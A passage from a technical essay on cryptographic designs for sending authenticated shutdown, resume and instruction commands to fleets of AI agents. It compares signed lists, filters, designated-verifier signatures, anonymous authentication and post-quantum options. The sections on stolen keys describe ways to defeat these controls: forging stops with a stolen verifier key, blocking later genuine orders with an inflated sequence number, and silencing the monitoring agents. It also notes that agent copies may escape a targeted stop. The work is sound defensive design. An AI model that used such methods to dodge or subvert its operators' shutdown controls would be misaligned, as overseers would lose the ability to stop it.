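They compared three ways of sending a command over LoRa, measuring the computation on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi 3 and calculating the time on the air:

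| Method | Sending | Computing and checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed filter | 781 s | 8 s | 789 s |
| Signed list | 2,560 s | 0.4 s | about 2,560 s |
| ABA | 20,480 s | 320 s | 20,800 s |

These times are for a command to 10,000,000 devices. Watanabe and colleagues give that number for their power measurements, and it also fits the sending times, since 10,000,000 identifiers of 64 bits take 2,560 seconds to send at 250 kilobits per second. At this scale, the filter saves almost half an hour. With 1,000 addressees, the signed list takes 0.26 seconds to send over the same link, and the shortest filter in the table takes 0.06 seconds. The developer would save a fifth of a second but would stop 976 agents by mistake.

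On faster networks, the filter loses its advantage when there are many addressees, because building and checking a large filter takes longer than handling a list. Watanabe and colleagues estimate that above 100 megabits per second, the filter is faster only for fewer than 700,000 addressees. They also estimate that a battery pack would run the Raspberry Pi only slightly longer with the filter, for 21 hours instead of 20.

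### A designated-verifier scheme in name only

Watanabe and colleagues call their scheme a centralised MDVS because a single manager does all the signing. But each device's "verification key" consists of values that anyone can compute from its identifier, and the signature is ordinary. Like the signed list, the scheme therefore offers neither deniability nor anonymity.

In exchange, the devices hold no secrets, and the attacker in the unforgeability game has every verification key. For a developer who sees little value in deniable orders, this is a better choice than ABA. But the signed list has the same advantage and produces no false positives.

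### The ITU report

The 2023 technical report from ITU-T describes both approaches, one based on MACs and the other on a signed filter. It contains no mandatory rules, although a press release, Yokohama National University's *遠隔からの IoT 機器制御用セキュアシステムを国際標準化* (2024), calls it an international standard. According to the press release, the proposal came from the research group of Junji Shikata, a co-author of both ABA and *IoT-REX*, so the report is not an independent endorsement of the designs. ITU-T took up the proposal as a work item in May 2022, approved the report in September 2023 and issued it in February 2024.

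Its MAC-based scheme resembles the shorter one by Kobayashi and colleagues. The manager picks a random number, includes it in a MAC for each addressee and sends the unlabelled tags in random order. A device computes the tag it expects and compares it with each tag in the message.

Neither of the report's procedures is safe to use exactly as written, because a recorded "stop" command would work again later. Neither includes a counter or an expiry time, and devices do not check whether they have seen the manager's random number before. A developer would have to put a sequence number and an expiry time in the command itself. The report also requires every device to detect and reject a command that an attacker has altered. The MAC-based scheme does not meet this requirement, because a device will obey if its own tag is intact, even if the attacker has garbled all the others.

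ITU-T also states that the size of a signed filter does not depend on the number of addressees. This is true only if the manager fixes the size in advance and accepts more errors as the number of addressees grows. If a filter has an error rate of 1 in 1,024 with 1,000 addressees, a filter of the same length for 10,000 addressees has an error rate of about one half. A developer who used it to stop 10,000 agents in a fleet of a million would wrongly stop almost 500,000 others.

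The report's examples show why device managers want such commands. Sensors that monitor water pipes may be buried across a whole town, and the operator can switch off those at the end of their working lives and start their replacements without digging. In a smart home, the manufacturer installs the keys and a service company sends the commands, but the residents must agree to emergency stops. The developer, host and customer of an AI agent divide their roles in a similar way.

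ITU-T prefers the MAC-based scheme for emergency stops of infected devices that handle confidential data, such as cameras, because an anonymous command does not alert attackers or malicious insiders. It prefers the signed filter for less urgent jobs such as routine updates. For emergency stops of AI agents, the signed filter seems better, because an attacker inside the agents will notice when they stop, and the developer gains more from an order that any host can check.

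The report also suggests that the manager can attach an adapter that receives commands over a separate network, to stop a device whose own software no longer works. ITU-T expects such failures to be rare, since malware usually leaves a device working so that attackers can exploit it. For an agent, the equivalent would be a separate program on the host that checks the command and ends the agent's process.

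All these schemes require the manager to know which identifier belongs to which device. ITU-T warns that a device's network address may change as it moves, so the manager must track which address corresponds to which permanent identifier. This is harder with agents, because a host can copy a running instance in seconds. If the copy keeps the original's identifier, both will obey the command. If the copy gets a new identifier that the developer doesn't know about, it will check the signature, find that the command is meant for a different agent, and keep running the malicious plug-in.

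## How short the command can be and how costly it is to check

The address takes up most of a shutdown command. With 64-bit identifiers, the signed list for the running example is about 8 kilobytes, of which the signature takes up only 64 bytes. The developer can shorten the list, but only down to a minimum length given by a counting argument. Deniability and anonymity both raise that minimum.

### Naming 1,000 agents in a million

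There are six ways to choose two agents out of four. Two bits can distinguish only four cases, so an address that can identify any of the six pairs needs three bits. A fleet of 1,000,000 agents contains about 2^11,400 groups of 1,000, so an address that can identify any of these groups without error needs about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes.

The developer can get very close to this limit by numbering the agents from 1 to 1,000,000, sorting the addressees' numbers and sending only the gaps between them. The average gap is about 1,000. To encode a gap, the developer subtracts 1 and divides by 512, then sends the quotient as that many 1s followed by a 0, and the remainder as nine bits. For a gap of 1,300, the quotient is 2 and the remainder is 275, so the code is 110 followed by 100010011. If the addressees are scattered at random, each gap takes 11.5 bits on average, so the whole list takes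 about 11,500 bits. An ordinary signature brings the command to about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes.

The list of gaps is shorter than any of the signed filters in the previous section, and it stops no agent by mistake. A Bloom filter would be shorter only if it stopped about 4,000 healthy agents.

The limit applies to arbitrary groups, but the developer may be able to describe the group by something its members share. The developer could put a 256-bit hash of the malicious plug-in in the command and order every agent that has loaded that plug-in to stop. Such a command would also reach copies of agents that the developer doesn't know about. However, it relies on each agent's program keeping an accurate record of what the agent has loaded, and the malicious plug-in may have altered that record.

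### What deniability adds

Damgård and colleagues proved that an MDVS signature must grow at least in proportion to the number of designated verifiers if the scheme is strongly unforgeable and any subset of verifiers can simulate a signature. Their proof uses the signature to carry a secret message:

1. A sender and a receiver both get the secret keys of all the verifiers in D.
2. The sender picks any subset C of D and uses its keys to simulate a signature on a fixed text.
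3. The receiver checks the signature with every key in D. The keys in C accept it, because a simulation must look real even to someone who holds those keys. The other keys reject it, because the scheme is strongly unforgeable.
4. The receiver now knows C. Since D has 2^|D| subsets, the signature must contain at least |D| bits to tell them all apart.

With three verifiers there are eight subsets, so the signature needs three bits. With 1,000 agents it needs about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The proof concerns simulated signatures, but real ones must be just as long, or outsiders could tell the two apart by length. If the developer also sends the list D, the two limits add up to about 12,400 bits.

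Known schemes produce much longer commands than this. The construction with one DVS per agent needs a tag and a MAC for each addressee. At 128 bits each, these take 32 kilobytes for 1,000 agents, not counting the list and the combined zero-knowledge proof.

Signatures can be constant-size if the developer gives up one of the two properties. Damgård and colleagues list an earlier constant-size scheme that is consistent and strongly unforgeable, but all the verifiers must cooperate to simulate a signature. The full set is then the only possible C, so the signature doesn't need to encode a subset. In another constant-size scheme, a single verifier can simulate a signature, but the other verifiers accept the fake. That would be disastrous for shutdown commands, because a thief with one agent's key could stop others.

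The functional-encryption scheme keeps strong unforgeability but limits the number of colluding verifiers to t, and its signatures grow with t instead of |D|. If t is 10, 1,000 verifiers can form about 2^78 colluding subsets of at most 10 members, so the same argument requires only 78 bits. This excludes the list D, which is also in the ciphertext and still needs 11,400 bits.

A cap of 10 would be too low for the running example. If the 1,000 agents run on 40 hosts, each host holds about 25 addressees' keys. A host could show that all 25 keys accept the command. A simulated command can satisfy at most 10 keys, so this would prove the command real. To keep its deniability against any group of hosts, the developer would have to set the cap, t, to 1,000, which would eliminate the saving.

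### What anonymity adds

In the shortest ABA scheme by Kobayashi and colleagues, a command takes (|S| + 2)·κ bits, where |S| is the number of addressees and κ is the security parameter, which determines how hard the scheme is to break. With κ = 128, a command to 1,000 agents takes 128,256 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. If the command must also hide the number of addressees, its length becomes (N + 2)·κ bits, where N is the number of agents in the fleet. For a fleet of a million agents, that is about 16 megabytes.

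Kobayashi and colleagues also show that other schemes can't do much better, provided that they share certain features of existing ones. They give the full argument for anonymous encryption and take a similar approach to authentication. The main assumptions are:

- The message consists of separate parts, and each addressee can read it by using at least one of them.
- The key material that produces a part determines which secrets are needed to open it.
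- Each part takes at least κ bits.

If there were fewer parts than addressees, two addressees would share a part and open it with the same secrets. An attacker with one addressee's key could use those secrets to find out about the other, so the scheme would not be anonymous.

Kobayashi and colleagues checked that the first two assumptions fit most existing schemes. The third is a generalisation from known constructions, whose parts usually consist of whole mathematical objects of at least κ bits, so a scheme that works in a completely different way might be shorter.

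If a command must hide the number of addressees, a counting argument alone gives a much lower minimum length. All commands must then have the same length, whichever of the 2^1,000,000 possible sets they address, so each must be at least 1,000,000 bits, or 125 kilobytes. Kiayias and Samari earlier proved a similar minimum for anonymous encryption, and according to Kobayashi and colleagues, no known scheme reaches it.

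A developer could also shorten the tags to 64 bits, which would shrink the 16-kilobyte command to about 8 kilobytes. The chance that any of the other 999,000 agents would find a matching tag by accident is about 1 in 18 billion. To fool one agent, an attacker would have to send it about 2^54 messages with 1,000 guessed tags each. The agents' secret keys must stay long, because an attacker can test guesses at a key on its own computers.

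A weaker definition of anonymity, called outsider anonymity, allows much shorter messages, but it assumes that no addressee is malicious, so it does not suit a shutdown command.

### Security, length and free choice

Aono and Shikata (2023) wanted to control a billion devices at once. At 128 bits per device, a command that hides even the number of addressees would take 16 gigabytes. They found that a scheme can't combine security, short commands and the freedom to choose any set of devices. They kept the first two and restricted the choice of devices, so the length of their commands grows only with the logarithm of the number of target devices.

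Such short commands require a restriction because there are far more possible groups of agents than commands. For a fleet of a million, the base-2 logarithm of the fleet size is about 20. A command made of 20 values of 128 bits would have 2,560 bits and could distinguish at most 2^2,560 groups. The fleet contains about 2^11,400 groups of 1,000, so almost none of them would have a command.

A simple pattern scheme (not Aono and Shikata's construction) illustrates the problem. Every agent has a 20-bit identifier, and a command fixes some of the bits and leaves the others open. If the first ten bits identify the customer, a command that fixes only those bits reaches all 1,024 of that customer's identifiers. Each bit can be fixed to 0, fixed to 1, or left open, so there are 3^20 patterns, about 3.5 billion, and a pattern fits into 32 bits.

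But a malicious plug-in may have spread to 1,000 agents with nothing else in common. Among 1,000 random identifiers, only about ten pairs differ in exactly one bit, so only about ten patterns could cover two addressees each. The developer would need about 990 patterns, which take nearly 32,000 bits, almost three times as many as the list of gaps. Restricted addressing works well for groups that the developer can plan for, such as all the agents of one customer or all those running one software version.

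### The cost of checking

To check a signed list, an agent hashes 1.5 kilobytes of data, verifies one signature and looks for its own number. This takes well under a millisecond on a server. ABA also takes little computation to check, since an agent computes only one MAC.

An MDVS can take much more computation to check. In the construction with one DVS per agent, every addressee must check the combined proof, which covers all 1,000 pairs. If each pair took a millisecond, each agent would need a second, and the 1,000 agents together would use 1,000 seconds of processor time. Doubling the number of addressees would double the work for each agent and quadruple the total. Some modern proof systems produce proofs that are quick to check whatever they prove, but each agent would still have to read all the pairs. An agent should check its own MAC before it starts on the proof, so that an attacker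 can't keep it busy checking junk messages.

With a Merkle tree, by contrast, each agent receives only the data it needs to confirm that it is on the list. Suppose the developer wants to stop four agents. It hashes their identifiers to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. It hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root, and signs the root along with the command. Agent 3 receives the command, the signature, h₄ and h₁₂. It computes h₃ from its own identifier, hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, and hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root. If the signature is valid for this root and the command, agent 3 is on the list.

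With 1,000 addressees, the tree has ten levels above the identifiers' hashes, so each agent receives a path of ten 256-bit hashes, or 320 bytes. The agent computes 11 hashes and checks one signature. Doubling the number of addressees adds only one hash to each agent's path.

The developer should add a random value to each identifier before hashing it and send each agent only its own value. Otherwise, an agent could hash all million identifiers and find out which one produced the neighbouring hash in its path. With the random value and the signature, the command takes about 400 bytes.

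Separately signed orders would be shorter still and easier to check. The tree is better when signing is slow or closely guarded, for example if the signing key is in offline hardware and two people must approve each use. They would approve one signature instead of 1,000, and an ordinary server could then hand out the paths. Like separate orders, a tree does not guarantee consistency. Faulty software could send an agent a wrong path, but anyone with a copy of the tree can supply the correct one.

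### Whether size matters in a data centre

These are the calculated transfer times for a command to 1,000 of the million agents. They assume that each agent has a connection of 1 gigabit per second and that the developer sends a separate copy to every recipient over a single link of 10 gigabits per second:

| Command | Size | Time for one agent | Time for all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle path, sent only to the 1,000 addressees | 0.4 kB | 3 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
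| Signed list of gaps | 1.5 kB | 12 microseconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Signed list, 64-bit identifiers | 8 kB | 65 microseconds | 6.5 seconds |
| ABA, addressees hidden | 16 kB | 0.13 milliseconds | 13 seconds |
| MDVS with one DVS per agent, without the list or the proof | 32 kB | 0.26 milliseconds | 26 seconds |
| ABA, number of addressees also hidden | 16 MB | 0.13 seconds | 3.6 hours |

For a single agent, the differences hardly matter, because even the shortest message takes tens of milliseconds to cross a continent, far longer than any of the transfer times except the last.

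Size matters more when the developer sends the command to the whole fleet, but they can reduce the load by sending one copy to each host. With 25 agents per host, the fleet has 40,000 hosts, and the 16-megabyte command would reach all of them in under nine minutes. That is still too slow for an emergency, so a developer would need a very good reason to hide the number of addressees. The other commands would take about a second or less, so their length is no reason to choose one over another.

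### Post-quantum options

Most of the sizes above assume cryptography that a developer should no longer choose for a new system. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use different mathematics and are not affected. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

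*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Nearly all ordinary signatures in use today rely on one or the other, including the 512-bit signatures assumed so far.

If the signature scheme were broken, an attacker could compute the developer's secret key from the public key in every agent and stop the whole fleet. The developer would have to send the agents a new key while the old one was still secure. The agents would use the old key to check the message delivering the new one, so an attacker who had broken the old key could forge that message.

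The danger starts even earlier if a command hides its addressees with vulnerable encryption, because an attacker could record the command now and learn its addressees once the encryption fails. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

The signed list is the easiest design to repair, because the developer only has to replace one signature. NIST published two suitable standards in 2024. ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), has signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions and uses structures similar to the Merkle tree, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes. With the list of gaps, the command would take about 3.9 kilobytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA and 9.3 kilobytes with the smallest version of SLH-DSA, and in both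 cases the signature would be longer than the address.

ABA needs little change to resist quantum computers, because MACs don't depend on the mathematics behind RSA or elliptic curves. Quantum computers could speed up the search for a secret key, but 256-bit keys would still leave a comfortable security margin.

MDVS schemes need the most work to resist quantum computers. The either-or proof, the shared-key DVS and ElGamal encryption all rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, as elliptic-curve cryptography does. The faster scheme by Damgård and colleagues uses Paillier encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, as RSA does. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their post-quantum versions practical, but signatures would become much longer in a scheme that encrypts something separately to each addressee. With ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum encryption standard, each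 ciphertext takes at least 768 bytes, so the ciphertexts for 1,000 agents would take at least 768 kilobytes.

Two schemes from 2025 are designed to produce compact post-quantum signatures for a single designated verifier. CSI-SDVS, by Renan and colleagues, uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Its security relies on a different mathematical problem from ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography. The signer and the verifier can each compute the same curve from their own secret key, the other's public key and a random number z. The 64-byte signature consists of two 256-bit values, z and a hash of that curve together with the message.

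LaSDVS, a lattice-based scheme by Poddar and colleagues, has signatures of (2(l + k) + 1)·n·log q bits by their detailed count, where n and q set the size of the lattice problem. Because l + k grows with log q, the signature size grows with n·(log q)², which is faster than the O(n log q) they report when comparing the scheme with earlier ones at O(n²). They give no sizes in bytes, but with fairly small values, such as n = 512, a 20-bit q and l + k = 21, the formula gives about 55 kilobytes for one signature.

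Renan and colleagues also list an isogeny scheme that Khuc and colleagues published in 2025. For 1,000 agents, the developer would need a separate signature for each:

| Scheme | One public key | One signature | Signatures for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI-SDVS | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 kB |
| Khuc and colleagues | 16 kB | 862 bytes | 862 kB |
| LaSDVS, with the example values | 54 kB | 55 kB | 55 MB |

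The developer also needs the public key of every agent it might want to stop. For a million agents, these keys would take up 64 megabytes with CSI-SDVS, 16 gigabytes with the scheme by Khuc and colleagues, and 54 gigabytes with LaSDVS.

CSI-SDVS is the most compact of the three, but each signature has only one verifier. To get consistency, the developer would have to add a combined proof. Renan and colleagues provide neither that proof nor running times. The mathematics is also a risk, because attacks published in 2022 broke SIDH, a related isogeny system, and with it an earlier designated-verifier scheme. Those attacks do not apply to CSI-SDVS, but cryptographers disagree about how well its parameters would withstand a quantum computer.

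Lattice schemes can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack recovers keys from a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), so anyone can run the code to confirm that it works. HAWK is not a NIST standard, and the attack affected no production systems.

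*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster and to design those systems so that algorithms can be changed. A developer could prepare for one algorithm failing by giving every agent two public keys, one for ML-DSA and one for SLH-DSA, and requiring both signatures on every command. An attacker would then have to break both the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA to forge a command. With the smallest version of each signature and the list of gaps, the command would take 11.7 kilobytes, and an agent in a data centre would receive it in about a tenth of a millisecond.

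## What a stolen agent key lets an attacker do

With an MDVS, each agent holds a secret verifier key, and an attacker who steals it can send that agent forged commands without breaking the signature scheme. A signed list avoids this risk because agents check commands with a public key and have no secret key to steal. The MDVS weakness follows from deniability itself, so a better scheme cannot remove it.

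### Why deniability allows forgery

Suppose a thief has copied the verifier key of agent 7. In the off-the-record game, an outsider who has the same key receives a signature on a command. Either the developer made it or agent 7 simulated it, with equal probability, and the outsider must not be able to tell which. But the outsider can run agent 7's own check:

1. The developer's signatures always pass, because the scheme is correct.
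2. Let p be the probability that a simulated signature passes.
3. The outsider guesses "real" if the signature passes and "simulated" if it fails. The guess is right with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − p) = 1 − p/2.
4. This beats a coin flip by (1 − p)/2. The scheme is deniable only if that advantage is negligible, so p must be almost exactly 1.

If simulated signatures passed only 90% of the time, for example, the outsider would guess correctly 55% of the time.

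A simulation made with agent 7's key therefore almost always passes agent 7's check. The thief can make one, since it takes only that key and public information. As Damgård and colleagues put it, a simulation is a valid forgery for the verifiers whose keys were used to make it.

The worked example with tiny numbers contains such a forgery. The agent used its secret key, 7, to simulate the developer's signature on "resume", and the result passed all three checks. A thief with that key can compute the same numbers and send them to the agent, which will accept them as the developer's.

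The proof works only if the outsider has the agent's key. An encrypted ordinary signature satisfies the weaker definition described earlier, in which the outsider never sees that key. A thief with the decryption key could read such a command but not forge one. However, the agent's host could publish the decrypted signature, and the host is one of the parties most likely to leak a command.

### What a forged command can do

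Forging commands to an agent is useful to an attacker who can read the agent's verifier key but can't change its program, for example because the key was in a backup, a crash report or a file that somebody tricked the agent into printing. An attacker who already controls the program doesn't need to forge commands. If the developer removes the attacker but leaves the old verifier key in place, the attacker can still forge commands to the agent from outside.

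The damage depends on which commands the agent obeys. A false "stop" might leave a payroll run half finished, or switch off a fraud-detection agent just before the fraud begins. A false "resume" could restart an agent that the developer stopped because of a malicious plug-in. The worst case is a false change of instructions, such as one to install a new plug-in or send all output to a different address. In the system Watanabe and colleagues describe, a manager can make any subset of devices execute arbitrary commands, which they present as an advantage. That is reasonable when the devices hold no secrets, but if the commands were signed with an MDVS, a stolen key would give the thief remote control of the agent.

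A thief can also block later commands by forging a harmless one with the largest sequence number that the field can hold. The agent accepts it, stores the number and rejects every later genuine command as a replay. To prevent this, the developer could use the time of issue as the sequence number and have agents reject numbers from the future. A forged command could then block only genuine commands that the developer issued before it.

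The developer can limit the damage further by using MDVS only for "stop" commands. Agents would accept "resume" and new instructions only if the developer signed them with an ordinary signature, using a separate key. A thief could then stop the agents whose keys they hold, but could not restart or redirect them.

A thief could still disable the fraud-detecting agent with a false stop. A signed "resume" would also prove that the developer had stopped the agent, which the deniable signature was meant to hide. The developer could avoid this by signing the same start permission every time any agent starts, whatever the reason.

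### How far one theft reaches

The schemes differ in how many agents a thief can command after stealing the secrets of just one:

| Scheme | What one agent holds | Agents that accept the thief's commands |
|---|---|---|
| One MAC key for the whole fleet | The shared key | All 1,000,000 |
| MDVS in which one verifier can fool the others | Its own verifier key | Any group that includes the agent whose key the thief has |
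| Strongly unforgeable MDVS | Its own verifier key | That agent |
| ABA | Its own verifier key | That agent |
| Signed list or signed filter | No secret | None |

According to Damgård and colleagues, a 2012 scheme by Tian lets one verifier fool the others. Whoever simulates a signature also chooses the designated set, so a thief who steals one agent's key could presumably designate the entire fleet, which would be as bad as stealing a shared MAC key.

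In ABA, stolen keys do not endanger the other agents. Minematsu and colleagues prove that the chance of fooling any of the remaining devices is at most the number of devices times the chance of forging one MAC, plus a negligible term for the pseudorandom function. With a million agents and ideal 128-bit tags, the MAC part is about 1 in 2^108.

These guarantees assume that no two agents share a key. But a developer might start 1,000 agents from one saved image that contains a verifier key, or a host might copy a running agent to handle more work. All the copies accept commands made with that key, so a thief who steals it from one copy can command them all. If the whole fleet starts from that image, a strongly unforgeable MDVS protects it no better than a shared MAC key.

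Each agent should therefore generate its verifier key after it starts, and generate a new one whenever somebody copies the agent or restores it from a backup. An agent may be unable to tell that it is a copy, so the software that makes the copy has to trigger the key change.

### Partial shutdowns despite consistency

Consistency does not prevent a thief from stopping only part of a group, because it covers only uncompromised agents. An agent counts as compromised once its key leaks, even if its program still works correctly.

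A thief who has the keys of 400 of the 1,000 agents can use them to simulate a "stop" addressed to all 1,000. The 400 will accept the command and the other 600 will reject it. A host that relies on consistency and sees one of the 400 stop will wrongly conclude that the developer gave the order. It might then end the processes of the other agents it runs, including some whose keys the thief never had. A host should therefore act only on an order that it has checked with its own key.

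A partial shutdown can do more harm than a complete one. If 20 of the agents monitor the other 980 for errors, a thief needs only those 20 agents' keys to shut them down and leave the rest running.

A thief can also make some agents ignore a genuine command. Suppose the developer sends command 58 to stop all 1,000 agents. Before it arrives, the thief sends the 400 agents a forged command, numbered 59, to carry on as before. When command 58 arrives, the other 600 agents stop, but the 400 reject it as a replay because they have already accepted a higher number. The scheme is still consistent in the formal sense, because all 1,000 agents would have accepted the developer's signature. This attack fails on a channel that carries only "stop" commands, because the forged command would itself stop the 400 agents.

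### Keeping the simulation secret out of the agent

An agent has to check commands but never has to simulate them, and the construction by Chakraborty and colleagues uses different secrets for the two tasks. Agent i has a decryption key, which decrypts the bit indicating whether to accept a command, and a value x_i, which is needed to simulate one. In every version of the scheme, the checking algorithm receives the agent's whole secret key but never uses x_i, so the agent could keep only the decryption key while somebody stores x_i offline.

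A thief who copies the decryption key could read the agent's bit in any command but apparently could not forge a command. Under the scheme's unforgeability rule, a command that agent i accepts must contain either the developer's secret or x_i, and the thief has neither.

This is an inference from the construction, not a theorem in the paper. In the paper's unforgeability game, the attacker gets either an agent's whole secret key or none of it. But the proof seems to need only a small change to cover theft of the decryption key alone. It relies on the encryption of the record, the one-way function and the zero-knowledge proofs, and never on the secrecy of the encryption to the agents.

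In the final version, each agent has two sets of keys, and a single coin flip decides which decryption key and which x it keeps. The proof requires that the attacker not know which x the agent kept, but a stolen decryption key reveals this because the same flip chose both. If separate flips chose the decryption key and x, the stolen key would not reveal which x the agent kept, and the rest of the proof appears to hold.

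The constructions by Damgård and colleagues seem to allow the same split. In the MAC-based one, an agent needs its key-exchange secret to check its MAC and a second secret to simulate commands. A thief with only the first could compute a correct MAC but not the combined proof that must accompany it. In the functional-encryption scheme, an agent checks commands with its functional key and simulates them with an ordinary signing key. ABA does not allow a split, because it uses the same key to check and make MACs.

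Splitting the key is consistent with the proof at the start of this section, because anyone with both halves can still forge commands to the agent. Deniability therefore now depends on who keeps x_i.

If the developer keeps x_i or destroys it, the command is no longer deniable. A host can use the agent's decryption key to show an outsider that the agent's bit is 1. Only someone who knew the developer's secret or x_i could have made such a command, so if nobody else had either one, the developer must have made it.

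If the host keeps x_i in a safe, an outsider cannot rule out that the host used it to simulate the order, while a thief who breaks into the running agent still cannot forge anything. The host can forge commands to its own agents, but gains little because it can already stop them or change their programs. The developer would have to make sure that the host knows x_i, for the reasons given earlier about verifiers who do not know their own keys. This is the only version of the split worth the trouble, because a developer willing to give up deniability can use the signed list.

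### The developer's own secrets

The signed list removes the secrets from a million agents, but the developer still has a signing key. Anyone who steals that key can send any command to the whole fleet, and the same is true of the signing key in an MDVS.

In ABA, the equivalent is the manager's authentication key, from which the manager derives every device's key. Minematsu and colleagues note that the manager could instead generate an independent key for each device, which would require fewer cryptographic tools. This would also let the developer spread the risk. A million 128-bit keys take up only 16 megabytes, and if the developer divided them evenly among ten servers, a thief who broke into one server could command 100,000 agents instead of all of them.

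The functional-encryption scheme adds a master key, which creates the agents' functional keys. A thief who has it can create a functional key that outputs everything inside a command. The thief can then read the addressees of every recorded command and extract the developer's ordinary signature, which proves to anyone that the order was real. That signature covers the command m but not the addressee list D, so until the command expires, the thief can re-encrypt the signature with a different list and redirect a genuine "stop" to other agents. The developer could prevent this redirection by signing D together with m.

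The master key may also allow new forgeries. Damgård and colleagues suggest deriving each party's key pair from its identity and the master key, so that an identity always has the same keys. If the developer also derives its own keys this way, someone who steals the master key can recompute the developer's signing key and every agent's secrets. To guard against this, Damgård and colleagues propose dividing the master key among several institutions, which would have to cooperate to create each verifier key. That might suit a group of journalists, but a developer that starts thousands of agents an hour would need a joint computation for each one.

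In the faster scheme, anyone who learned the two secret primes from the set-up could decrypt the MAC keys in every command and tell real signatures from simulated ones. Several parties can jointly generate the product of the primes without any of them learning the primes.

The most dangerous secret is the decryption key behind the public parameters in the scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues. The security proof uses this key to extract a secret from a forged signature. As described earlier, a thief could use it to extract the developer's signing secret, x_S, from a single intercepted command.

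To recover from this theft, the developer would have to replace the public key, pk, in every agent as well as choose a new x_S. If it changed only x_S, the next command would contain the new secret encrypted under the old pk, and the attacker could decrypt it. An attacker who breaks the encryption scheme can also extract x_S, without stealing a key. Someone could record a command today and do this years later, so the developer should retire each signing secret long before that could happen.

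### Dividing the signing key

Threshold signing divides a signing key among several people or machines, a minimum number of whom must cooperate to sign. In the worked example, the developer's secret key was 3, with arithmetic modulo 11. To let any two of three engineers sign together, the developer picks a random line whose value at 0 is 3, such as 3 + 2u. It gives each engineer one of the values at u = 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9, and erases the original key. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can have any value at 0.

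Engineers 1 and 2 can sign "stop" without putting the key back together. Since 2·5 − 7 = 3, engineer 1 works with 2·5 = 10 and engineer 2 works with −7, which is 4 modulo 11. They then do the following:

1. Engineer 1 picks the random number 1 and sends 2^1 = 2. Engineer 2 picks 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. They multiply the two to get the commitment, A_S = 16.
2. They simulate the agent's branch and compute the hash as before, which gives the challenge e_S = 8.
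3. Engineer 1 computes 1 + 8·10 = 81, which is 4 modulo 11. Engineer 2 computes 3 + 8·4 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11. They add these to get the response, z_S = 6.

The commitment, challenge and response are the same as in the developer's original signature, so the agents need no new software. Real protocols add safeguards against a dishonest engineer who chooses a value after seeing the other engineer's.

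This works because the response is a simple sum. Threshold signing is harder with ML-DSA, and harder still with SLH-DSA, because hashing two parts of a key separately does not give two parts of the correct hash. It is also hard in the scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues, where the signer has to encrypt x_S and prove statements about it. The engineers would need a general method for computing on divided secrets.

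A simpler alternative is to require several complete signatures. The Internet-Draft *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies this for people who approve agents' actions. A minimum number of people on a list must sign the same action with their own devices, by default within 15 minutes. The rules also reject two signatures from the same device key, in case someone has registered one device under two names.

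The developer could build five engineers' public keys into every agent and require any two of the engineers to sign each shutdown order. A thief would then have to steal two engineers' private keys to forge an order. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, the second signature adds 2.4 kilobytes. Unlike a threshold signature, this method reveals which engineers signed.

Schrock's rules treat any doubt as a refusal. That makes sense before an agent moves money, but refusing a shutdown order leaves the agents running. The developer should therefore require fewer signatures for "stop" than for "resume" or new instructions. The draft also rejects the whole set if one signature is invalid, although it tries to screen out bad signatures as they arrive. An agent that receives a shutdown order should ignore invalid signatures and count the valid ones. Otherwise, one saboteur could block an order that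 enough other engineers had signed.

Neither method protects against the theft of an agent's verifier key. The thief can simulate the developer's signature without the developer's key, so it doesn't matter how many people share that key.

### Replacing stolen keys

Replacing verifier keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. Each agent could generate a new key every day and register the public part with the developer, which for a million agents means about 12 registrations a second. The agent must not use the old key as its only proof of identity when it registers a new one. The host could confirm each registration instead. Otherwise, a thief who had copied the old key could register a new one in the agent's name. The developer would then address its commands to the thief's key, and the real agent would reject them.

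In ABA, an identifier always produces the same key, and the same is true of the functional-encryption scheme if the developer derives keys as suggested. To replace a key, the developer would have to add a date or version number to the agent's identifier.

If the developer learns of a theft, it should revoke the stolen verifier key without waiting for the next replacement. It has to tell the agent that uses the key, because the thief's forgeries work on that agent. Revoking an ordinary signing key would instead involve telling everyone who checks the developer's signatures to stop trusting that key. The agent cannot use the stolen key to check the revocation message, since the thief could forge a similar message that installs a key of their choice. Even a developer who wants deniable shutdown orders therefore needs ordinary signatures for managing keys. An outsider who obtained such a message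 would learn only that the developer had replaced an agent's key.

A stolen signing key is harder to replace because all million agents trust it. If they accept any new public key signed with the old key, the thief can install a key as easily as the developer can. The developer can prevent this by preparing the next key pair in advance, keeping its secret key offline and building a 256-bit hash of its public key into every agent. To switch keys, the developer publishes the next public key, along with a signed hash of the one after that, and each agent checks the new key against its stored hash. A thief who has only the current secret key cannot produce a public key that matches.

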